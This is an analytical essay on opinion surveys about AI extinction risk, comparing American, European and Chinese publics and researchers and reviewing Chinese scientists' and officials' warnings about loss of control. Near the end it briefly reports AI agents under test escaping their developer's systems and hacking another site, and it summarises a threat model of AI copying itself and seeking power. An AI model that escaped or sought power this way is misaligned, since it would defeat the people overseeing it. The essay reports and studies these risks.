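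News reports also presented beliefs about risk as emotions. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but Public First had asked how large people thought the risk was. The largest group within the 63% saw only a moderate risk, and some of them may not fear it much.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American respondents were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). The share was almost the same in Britain in December 2025, when 75% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them saying "very concerned".

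Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher than the 46% in YouGov's 2023 American poll. Some of the difference probably reflects a real rise in concern, but the questions also differed. YouGov asked about the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that could "potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to be concerned about.

Many of these people may be thinking more of humans misusing AI than of AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September, likewise reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worry about people using them to harm others. Loss of control is still a common concern. Boston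 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about eight in ten Americans told The Associated Press-NORC Center in the autumn that it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control.

Some high figures depend on a condition in the question. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of US adults put the chance of "significant harm to humanity" at 61% or more when asked to assume that companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. Significant harm also includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. The institute published the letter calling for a pause, so it has an interest in the result.

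### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

Fewer people say extinction is likely when asked directly than express concern. The American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

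A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, so most of the 6% who ranked AI that highly must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

Voters who call extinction likely but give it low priority may not be indifferent to it. They may believe that no politician can do anything about it, expect it after their own lifetime, or have told a pollster "likely" without much thought. Rethink Priorities suspected in 2023 that some answers on this subject were pseudo-opinions, which people form only because someone has asked. Each of these explanations would produce the same gap between belief and priority.

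Public First found AI much higher on people's lists in another poll, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third of them ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. A person could count AI among several worries about the future and still vote on the cost of living. Many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, though job losses and misuse were also among the most common fears.

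The 15 countries included the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Poland, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, but not China. Politico's six-country poll also excluded China. A comparison of extinction fears in China and the West therefore has to use Beijing students surveyed in April 2024 and Western adults surveyed in September 2026, and AI improved enormously in between.

Westerners still choose AI far less often than other dangers when picking likely causes of extinction from a list. In YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 9% to 16% of people in each country put robots or AI among the three most likely causes, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2025 survey of 1,128 American citizens, also found that nuclear war was the most common choice, at 55%, followed by climate change at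 34% and a pandemic at 26%.

Such lists understate concern about AI in a way that a separate question does not. Someone who sees a moderate risk from AI but larger risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics has no choices left for AI. So a low rank for AI, among Westerners or students in Beijing, is poor evidence that people think it harmless.

The ranking is more useful for tracking one country over time. In 2016, 5% of respondents in Britain placed robots or AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. YouGov (2023) then reported a sudden ten-point rise in the year ChatGPT became widely known and the heads of AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

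### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

The students in Beijing were also less supportive of a pause than Americans were. Among the students, 35% supported a worldwide halt of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In the 2023 American polls, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

Part of this gap may be due to what the pollsters told people. One version of YouGov's question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had signed, added that other leaders disagreed, and found 51% support, at least seven points less than YouGov found. The students' question, as published, mentions no signatories. American support might also have been lower without any endorsement, but it would have had to fall another 16 points to reach 35%.

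Another Chinese poll seems to confirm the students' reluctance but is harder to interpret. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, reports on 566 people who filled in an online questionnaire by 4 April 2023, within a week of the letter. Of these, 33% wanted a pause, for systems more powerful than GPT-4 (27%) or for all large models (6%). Another 31% were opposed, and 30% believed a pause would not be effective.

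The American results have no category for people who thought a pause would fail. If the Chinese respondents who gave that answer had had to choose between supporting and opposing a pause, support could have been anywhere from 33% to 63%. The survey of Beijing students has no such category either, so it is better evidence that support was lower in China.

Of those 566 people, 91% supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, as did 81% of those who worked on large models. However, hardly anyone opposes such a framework in principle, and the question did not mention any drawbacks. Some who favoured a pause wrote that they feared AI would enslave humanity or destroy the world. Opponents of a pause tended to argue that development and governance should go together, or that nobody could make everyone stop.

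In September 2026 Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing to reduce the risks and continuing for significant benefits. In the United States 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24. With about 2,000 respondents in each country, a difference of up to three points could easily be chance even in random samples, so Americans and Germans may not differ, while the gap between Britain and Germany is probably real. The American 48% does not show a decline since 2023, because the earlier polls asked about a six-month pause and did not set the benefits against it.

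Offering people a middle option changes the results. When Quinnipiac University Poll gave Americans four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Many people who chose a pause in Politico's poll might therefore have been content with slower development.

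Political differences over a pause in AI development are larger in the United States than in Europe or Canada, according to Irtafax. Of those who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% favoured a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. On the left, 58% supported a pause, according to The Blaze. Yet 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so that belief cannot explain their disagreement over a pause.

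Competition with other countries may explain more of it. Nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States must not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead means taking risks, but in several of the six countries a majority would accept falling behind if that made development safer and more responsible, according to Digi24. CBS News found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China but also want it to slow down, and both could happen only if China slowed down too.

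Corvino and Li asked the students in Beijing whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 60.7% disagreed, while 25.7% agreed. The wording is awkward, because a student who expected AI to be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed. Corvino and Li acknowledge that support for cooperation also matches the Chinese government's position.

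None of the cited American polls included the same question. In a 2023 poll, 59% of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare. In another poll that year, 71% of US adults disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China.

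## What AI researchers say, by region

Pollsters have not asked the Chinese and Western publics the same question about extinction at the same time, but surveys of AI researchers have come closer. AI Impacts asked researchers around the world nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and it compares their answers by the region where they took their first degree. In October 2023, the median researcher educated in Asia put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 10%, compared with 5% for both North America and Europe.

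This is probably the reverse of what someone would expect from polls of the Chinese public alone. But the gap is less certain than it looks, because two later studies, which used other ways of questioning researchers, found rather different worries.

### Human-level AI in 30 years or in 74

The regional differences first appeared in forecasts of when AI would match people. In May and June 2016, AI Impacts and its academic partners surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 responded. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

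Each respondent gave three estimates, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average curve reached 50% after 30 years for respondents educated in Asia and after 74 years for those educated in North America. The gap was wider between China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 and 76 years. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted people's forecasts, so a difference in career stage is unlikely to explain the gap.

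Some respondents also forecast when machines could take over particular jobs. This table shows how many years after 2016 each group expected the chance of this to reach 50%.

| Occupation | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |

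The Asian group expected automation sooner than the North Americans in every row. The Europeans' answers followed no clear pattern. They expected machines to replace surgeons later than the North Americans did, but to replace AI researchers more than 40 years sooner.

These figures are weak evidence about European attitudes. Only 97 people in the whole survey answered the question about all occupations, which would be about 30 per region if they were evenly spread. The Asian figures are also inconsistent, because they show machines taking over all occupations five years before they take over AI research, which is itself an occupation.

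The gap in timing between Asia and North America has lasted, however. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the later results, reports a statistically significant difference in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. In 2023 the Asian group expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than all other regions combined. The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America alone, so the two figures do not show that the gap has shrunk.

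The exact dates are not very reliable because they depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied an even chance within 34. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the difference in wording can't have caused the regional gap, but it changed the forecast by more years than region did.

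### How 5% becomes 10%

The October 2023 survey was much larger. AI Impacts looked for the email address of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the regions on two kinds of question about extinction.

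In one kind of question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other kind, they directly estimated the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. This table gives the median answers by the region where respondents earned their first degree. The preprint has no separate European figures for the five effects, so Europeans are presumably part of "elsewhere" in those rows.

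| Median probability (%) | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, asked directly | 10 | 5 | 5 (Europe) |
| Extremely good | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two groups' risk estimates are the same in the last row, although it covers nearly the same outcome as the first row, which has attracted attention because one group's estimate is double the other's. On the five-way question, researchers educated in Asia were more hopeful than other researchers but assigned the same probability to the worst outcome.

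A median can also double when very few answers change. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the direct question. Among those asked about extinction caused by "future AI advances", 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. Among those asked about extinction caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when about half of a group answers 10% or more.

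Answers to the two versions of the question also show that people's estimates are not firm. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Respondents nevertheless gave it twice the median probability. The difference between the regions is the same size as this difference, which came from wording alone.

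A rough calculation shows that chance could produce different medians for Asia and North America. If the regions made up the same shares of those who answered the direct questions as of those who forecast high-level machine intelligence, about 1,000 people educated in Asia and 700 educated in North America answered one of the three versions. Even with random samples, the margin of error for the gap between the shares of each group giving at least 10% would be 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/700), or about 4.8 percentage points. A gap of two or three points, well within that margin, could put one median at 5% and the other at 10%. The true gap may be much larger, but we can't tell from the medians alone.

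If the difference is real, one explanation is that researchers educated in Asia are more confident that very powerful AI will arrive. The direct questions did not tell respondents to assume its arrival, so a more confident group would give higher answers even if it thought the machines no more dangerous. This explanation fits the group's forecasts of an earlier arrival, its extra weight on extremely good outcomes, and the lack of a gap on the five-way question, which told respondents to assume that the machines exist. It does not explain why the Asian group gave 10% on the direct question and only 5% on the five-way question, but the two differ in format and only the direct one mentions disempowerment.

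Researchers everywhere commonly consider both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes possible. In the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Where the "Asian" researchers are

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used the place where respondents earned their first degree as a proxy for country of origin. They noted that many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working outside Asia.

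The 10% covers people who studied anywhere in Asia, including countries such as India, Japan and South Korea, so it doesn't represent the views of researchers in Beijing's laboratories or in China as a whole. In 2016 Grace and colleagues reported a separate figure for China on timing, but the 2023 medians for extinction are for Asia as a whole.

Emigration makes the regional gap hard to interpret. If the gap persists among people who work in the same American offices, their upbringing or education may still influence their views, or they may still follow debates at home. But researchers who emigrate are an unusual group, and those who stayed might answer differently. Sorting respondents by both where they studied and where they work could separate these possibilities. This would require many respondents, because some groups, such as people who studied in Europe and work in China, would be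 very small.

Researchers in Asia were also less likely to take part, at 84% of the average rate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its reply to critics of the survey, Grace argues that this makes the overall risk estimate slightly too low, because more responses from Asia would have raised it. This assumes that the researchers in Asia who didn't respond hold similar views to those who did. The effect is small in any case, and it provides little information about the gap between regions.

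AI Impacts has since published the findings of its 2024 edition under the heading *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It describes the 2024 survey as the largest of its kind at the time, although its own 2023 edition had over a thousand more respondents. The medians of 10% and 5% date from October 2023, only months after the release of GPT-4, and researchers in any region may have changed their minds since.

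### The one thing that worries them most

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team used an open-ended question because it thought that asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 3,718 replies into 51 categories, with up to three for each reply.

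Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of replies, or about 126 people. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) was also a more common concern than existential risk.

The figure of 3% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, whereas AI Impacts combined extinction and severe disempowerment in one question. If no reply fell into more than one category, the three together make up 8.4%, just behind misinformation. However, some of the replies about control were probably about ordinary systems that make important decisions badly, and those about disempowerment included a loss of meaning through automation. The share worried about something like extinction is therefore small, somewhere between 3% and 8%.

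To find participants, O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers in four AI-related fields, posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 different authors, and the team emailed a random selection of 99,516, offering no payment. The team calls this convenience sampling, meant to give a deep understanding of researchers' views. After removing unfinished surveys and those without consent, it had 4,260 responses.

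Respondents came from 92 countries. Of those who named the country where they work, 25% said the United States, 11% Britain and 8% China, while 29% of respondents live in the European Union. The survey was available only in English, and everyone invited had published in English. These limits matter most for China, where the survey would have missed engineers and academics who publish only in Chinese. It may also have put off some who read English papers easily but dislike writing about their worries in English.

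The paper doesn't break down the worries by region. The team compared researchers based in Britain with the rest, because it wanted to compare its respondents with the British public, and found no substantial differences on any major issue. The paper reports no such check for China.

A breakdown by country would have revealed little. Eight per cent of the 3,765 people who named a country is about 300. If 3.4% of them had named existential risk, that would be ten people, with a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points even in a random sample. Chinese researchers could be almost twice as likely as Americans to name extinction, or only half as likely, and a survey of this size might not detect the difference.

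In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can match humans across most kinds of thinking. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. AI Impacts' forecasts suggest that researchers educated in Asia are more convinced that such systems are coming. If so, they might also name extinction more often.

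### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

The two surveys' results are compatible because AI Impacts asked researchers how likely extinction is, while UCL asked them to name their greatest worry. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity. When asked for their single greatest worry, three name extinction and the other 97 name something they consider far more likely, such as fraud or fake news. AI Impacts would report a median of 5% for this group, and UCL would report that 3% named extinction.

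The share of researchers who name extinction can't be worked out from the median probability they give it, or vice versa. If three researchers in the group were 90% sure of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, the share naming it could still be 3%, but the median probability would be zero.

AI Impacts' own survey suggests that the researchers in the two samples are not so different, as its respondents were more concerned about misuse and misinformation than about runaway AI, much like UCL's. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven AI-related scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Two scenarios tied at 73%: dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses,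 and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh.

Sceptics could still argue that someone who gives a 5% chance of everyone dying, but names bias or hype as the greatest worry, may not mean the 5% very seriously. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and few other worries about AI come close to that.

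People seldom choose their worries by multiplying the probability of each harm by the number of deaths it would cause. A driver may worry more about a parking fine than about a fatal crash. Researchers might name a harm they see in their own work, or one they think they can do something about. Even those who give extinction a high probability don't seem to always name it as their main worry. One in ten of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 25% or more. If the same was true of UCL's respondents, at least two-thirds of that tenth must have named a different worry, or described theirs in words that the UCL team put into another category.

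### The quarrel over framing

The two teams publicly disagree about whose question is better. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the 2023 survey undermines its value because it treats researchers as experts on the future, which their training doesn't make them. They say that asking for a number hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and that asking about extinction excludes other ideas of what the risk is. They also point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

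AI Impacts largely accepts the complaint about expertise. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no known skill in forecasting, and that their answers change with the wording of the questions. Grace argues in defence that governments have to bet on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes it down. People had also often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which even poor forecasts can disprove.

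The criticism is weaker on variety of opinion. The middle half of respondents' estimates for the chance of extinction from future AI advances spanned 19 percentage points, and the preprint repeatedly stresses how much respondents disagreed. This disagreement was lost mainly in the news coverage. According to Scientific American, the headlines in January 2024 were all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as though they had agreed on a figure.

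AI Impacts in turn criticises how UCL found its respondents. It puts UCL's response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the people they invited. AI Impacts had a higher response rate on either measure, probably because it paid people and sent several reminders. AI Impacts also complains that UCL was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey. That criticism no longer seems justified, since the 2026 paper describes where the names came from and how the team selected them.

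AI Impacts told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", to keep people with strong opinions from dominating the replies. It then looked separately at respondents who had thought little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and who were therefore unlikely to be campaigners. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was also 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, although it can't rule out every kind of bias.

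Another doubt is whether people who write "5%" mean it. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues discuss, researchers gave college graduates examples of very rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking about extinction from AI. The graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that this applies to AI researchers, because someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave somewhat higher answers than the others, with a median of 9%, though this may only show that worried people think about it more.

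Grace concedes a more serious limitation: nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues' open question avoids this problem because people described their fears themselves, but it misses any risk that someone would have named second.

Both teams also sometimes go beyond their data. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already trouble the public rather than speculate about future ones. Their survey cannot show that researchers want this, because people can name misinformation as their greatest worry and still want others to study extinction. In AI Impacts' survey, 70% said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does now. The question's examples of such research included long-term existential risk but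 also making AI systems easier to understand, so the 70% does not measure support for work on extinction alone.

This dispute makes it harder to compare regions, because the higher figure for Asia comes from the kind of question that O'Donovan and colleagues reject, and no figures for China or Asia have been published from the kind they prefer. It is not known whether researchers educated in Asia would also rank extinction higher on a list of worries.

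### Twenty-five interviews about an intelligence explosion

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about what might happen once AI systems can do AI research. The fear is an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI develops a better one until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

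A few participants also compared countries. A professor at a Chinese university had raised the idea of an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and said people there did not think it was possible and thought it was years away. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money, and do not think about AI taking over the world. Other participants described similar scepticism in Europe, particularly in Germany and Britain, and one PhD student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset".

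This is very thin evidence about any country. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25, about one in seven, agreed to an interview. They found ten of the 25 through their own contacts or other participants' recommendations, and the rest through relevant papers and conference workshops. Even a random sample of 25 would have had a margin of error of about 20 points for a result of 50%. For China, the paper quotes a single professor, who was describing the opinions of Weibo users who may not have been researchers. Field and colleagues call the international comparison speculative.

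The professor does not seem to share the scepticism. Elsewhere in the interviews, the same participant expected AI companies to remove humans from the research process "by all means" once people become the bottleneck, and feared that researchers would become irrelevant. If the study had only counted how many participants were sceptical themselves, its one identified participant from a Chinese university would have suggested that researchers in China are not sceptical.

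Chinese scepticism about an intelligence explosion is compatible with the AI Impacts forecasts, in which people educated in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than others do. AI could come to outperform people at every task through years of steady progress, without suddenly speeding up. Someone might expect that by 2040 and still think an explosion is science fiction. The professor's Weibo audience and researchers who publish at leading AI conferences are also different groups.

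A clearer division in the interviews was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading AI companies told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed AI improving itself and that their managers encouraged it. Some academics said that colleagues who raised the subject risked looking like cranks. Field and colleagues counted five companies as leading (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), all of which are American or have an American parent. A doctoral student's contrast between Germany and Silicon Valley may therefore reflect the difference between universities and AI companies as much as the difference between Europe and the United States.

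The type of employer seems to matter less to researchers' views on extinction risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction was 5% among researchers in both universities and industry.

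## What Chinese scientists and officials say about losing control of AI

Senior Chinese scientists have discussed machines escaping human control for at least a decade, mostly in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. Some people abroad assume there is no such discussion. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an English-language newsletter essay, quotes Thomas Mahnken of the American defence think tank CSBA, who told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks. The usual Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), also describes a skidding car and is as broad as the English phrase.

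### Huang, Zhou and Zhang

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory that was among the first in China to develop large language models. In 2015 he wrote that he saw no fundamental barrier to building a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people and help them overcome their physical limits, but added that humanity might meet either angels or devils.

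In a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, Huang and six colleagues named three sources of risk: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram notes that these roughly match the categories Western researchers use, but finds much of the paper confused. For instance, Huang and colleagues call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give machines human values, then say that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult. They also use "consciousness" both for a humanlike ability to learn and for whatever lets a machine evade control. Chinese warnings about conscious machines may therefore have little to do with feelings.

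Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023. By mid-2025 he preferred stronger defences, saying in an interview that nobody should blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and that people should build better shields instead. He did not withdraw his support for the pause, and claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime.

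The two positions are compatible if a pause gives people time to build shields. One weakness of the comparison is that a spear does nothing until someone throws it, whereas the worry about a misaligned system is that it would act on its own, possibly against the people building the shields. Huang has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic. His own academy has produced little safety research.

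Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, like Huang's academy. His best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that AI systems' safety should improve at the same rate as their capability. On a graph of safety against capability, progress would follow a 45-degree line.

Developers could follow this rule at any speed, as long as safety improved as fast as capability. They would first need a common unit, and nobody has a scale for comparing a gain in safety with a gain in mathematical ability. The rule would also preserve any existing gap. If capability starts at 60 and safety at 30, a 45-degree line takes them to 90 and 60. Zhou often points out that safety work lags behind, so closing the gap would require a steeper line for a while.

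The paper that introduced the rule sorts safety techniques into three layers. The first uses basic training to get a system's behaviour roughly right, the second lets people intervene more precisely, and the third has the system examine its own actions and its understanding of human values. Logogram considers this a list of research areas rather than a plan, because some of the techniques, such as reading a model's internal workings, are still goals. But Zhou's laboratory does work on these techniques, and Logogram credits it with one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China and much of the country's best testing for dangerous capabilities.

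Zhang Bo, who helped establish AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, said at a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of robots. He said they had expected this to happen only when machines came close to human intelligence, but it had happened while machine intelligence was "so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks, whose behaviour engineers could neither explain nor reliably steer.

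People could still have switched off those networks in 2022, so nobody had lost control of them by the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use. Zhang's claim is still relevant to the larger fear of losing control, because engineers who cannot steer a crude system have little reason to expect that a more intelligent one will be easier to steer. He has also said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines need restrictions.

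Zhang also thinks machines cannot become intelligent if they obey people completely, so their makers have to allow them some freedom and initiative. This is hard to reconcile with the official Chinese demand that AI be both advanced and controllable. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons and considered deepfake fraud more pressing. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers.

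### How far a public statement shows belief

Chinese experts who understand the political system seldom contradict the Communist Party in public, and some repeat a message because officials have told them to. Logogram argues that they still have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled, and that what they choose to say about those questions is some indication of what they think.

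A warning about losing control of AI is better evidence of the speaker's belief when someone who didn't believe it would have been unlikely to give it. Huang's articles from 2015 and 2021 are therefore better evidence of belief than similar warnings that followed a speech by Xi Jinping. As an invented example, suppose half of all senior scientists worry about losing control of AI. While the party has no position, 60% of the worried scientists and 10% of the others speak about the danger, so 86% of the speakers are worried. Then the country's leader endorses the subject, so speaking about it helps a scientist's standing, and 80% of the worried scientists and 60% of the others now do so. There are twice as many speakers as before, but only 57% of them are worried. The same thing happens whenever official approval mainly attracts people who were not worried before.

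Silence is harder to interpret. A scientist who says nothing may be unworried, busy or careful.

Logogram thinks it unlikely that Chinese experts talk about safety to lull other countries into slowing down, as some foreigners might suspect, because most of the statements it collected come from Chinese platforms and events with Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. It considers vanity a more plausible motive, since some experts may want to belong to a global class of farsighted thinkers, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Zhou's laboratory is stronger evidence of sincere concern than his speeches, because researchers who work on safety give up time they could spend on something else.

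In February 2026 the party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), printed a much starker warning from Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who had raised extinction at the UN. He said that training on human feedback, the standard way to give models human values, would very probably fail with superintelligence. He hoped such a system could develop empathy and altruism of its own. He said it was better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to lead humanity into ruin from which it could never recover. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

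Zeng had held such views for years, so the interview is better evidence of what party editors would print than of a change in his opinions. It was also politically convenient in that he addressed his appeal particularly to developed countries with advanced technology, which he said had a duty not to rush blindly into superintelligence.

### Xi's speech in July

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to the official bilingual text, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. He also spoke of 防范失控的措施 ("measures to forestall loss of control" in the official English).

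In the Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve these measures, a structure that the English version loses. He took rapid progress for granted and called for safeguards to keep pace, much as in Zhou's rule. He did not propose slowing down anywhere in the speech, and he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had also compared AI to a horse in 2023, when he told the Security Council that it must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. MIRI, an American advocacy group, includes both speeches in a collection of Chinese statements meant to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate. The collection also quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said in Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries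 would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore.

MIRI wrote that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", which is a fair inference, since few leaders would ask for measures against something they thought impossible. But Xi did not define loss of control, say how likely it was or mention extinction. Safety was the second of his four points, after innovation. In the same paragraph he condemned countries that stretch the idea of national security. *China also thinks AI could kill us*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint, interprets this as criticism of American restrictions on chip exports.

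China's cyberspace regulator had been more explicit in the 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework described AI that might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and become self-aware, and could then seek power and compete with humanity for control. Worried Western researchers describe nearly the same sequence of steps. The framework was published a year before the American warnings of September 2026.

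### The American warnings and the charge of fearmongering

Those warnings followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of its systems and hacked Hugging Face, a library of AI models. On 8 September the American news site Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced the same day that they had resigned because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

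Chinese readers heard about this quickly. On 10 September, Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, published a report with the words "doomsday warning" in its headline. The part translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the researchers' fears without mocking them.

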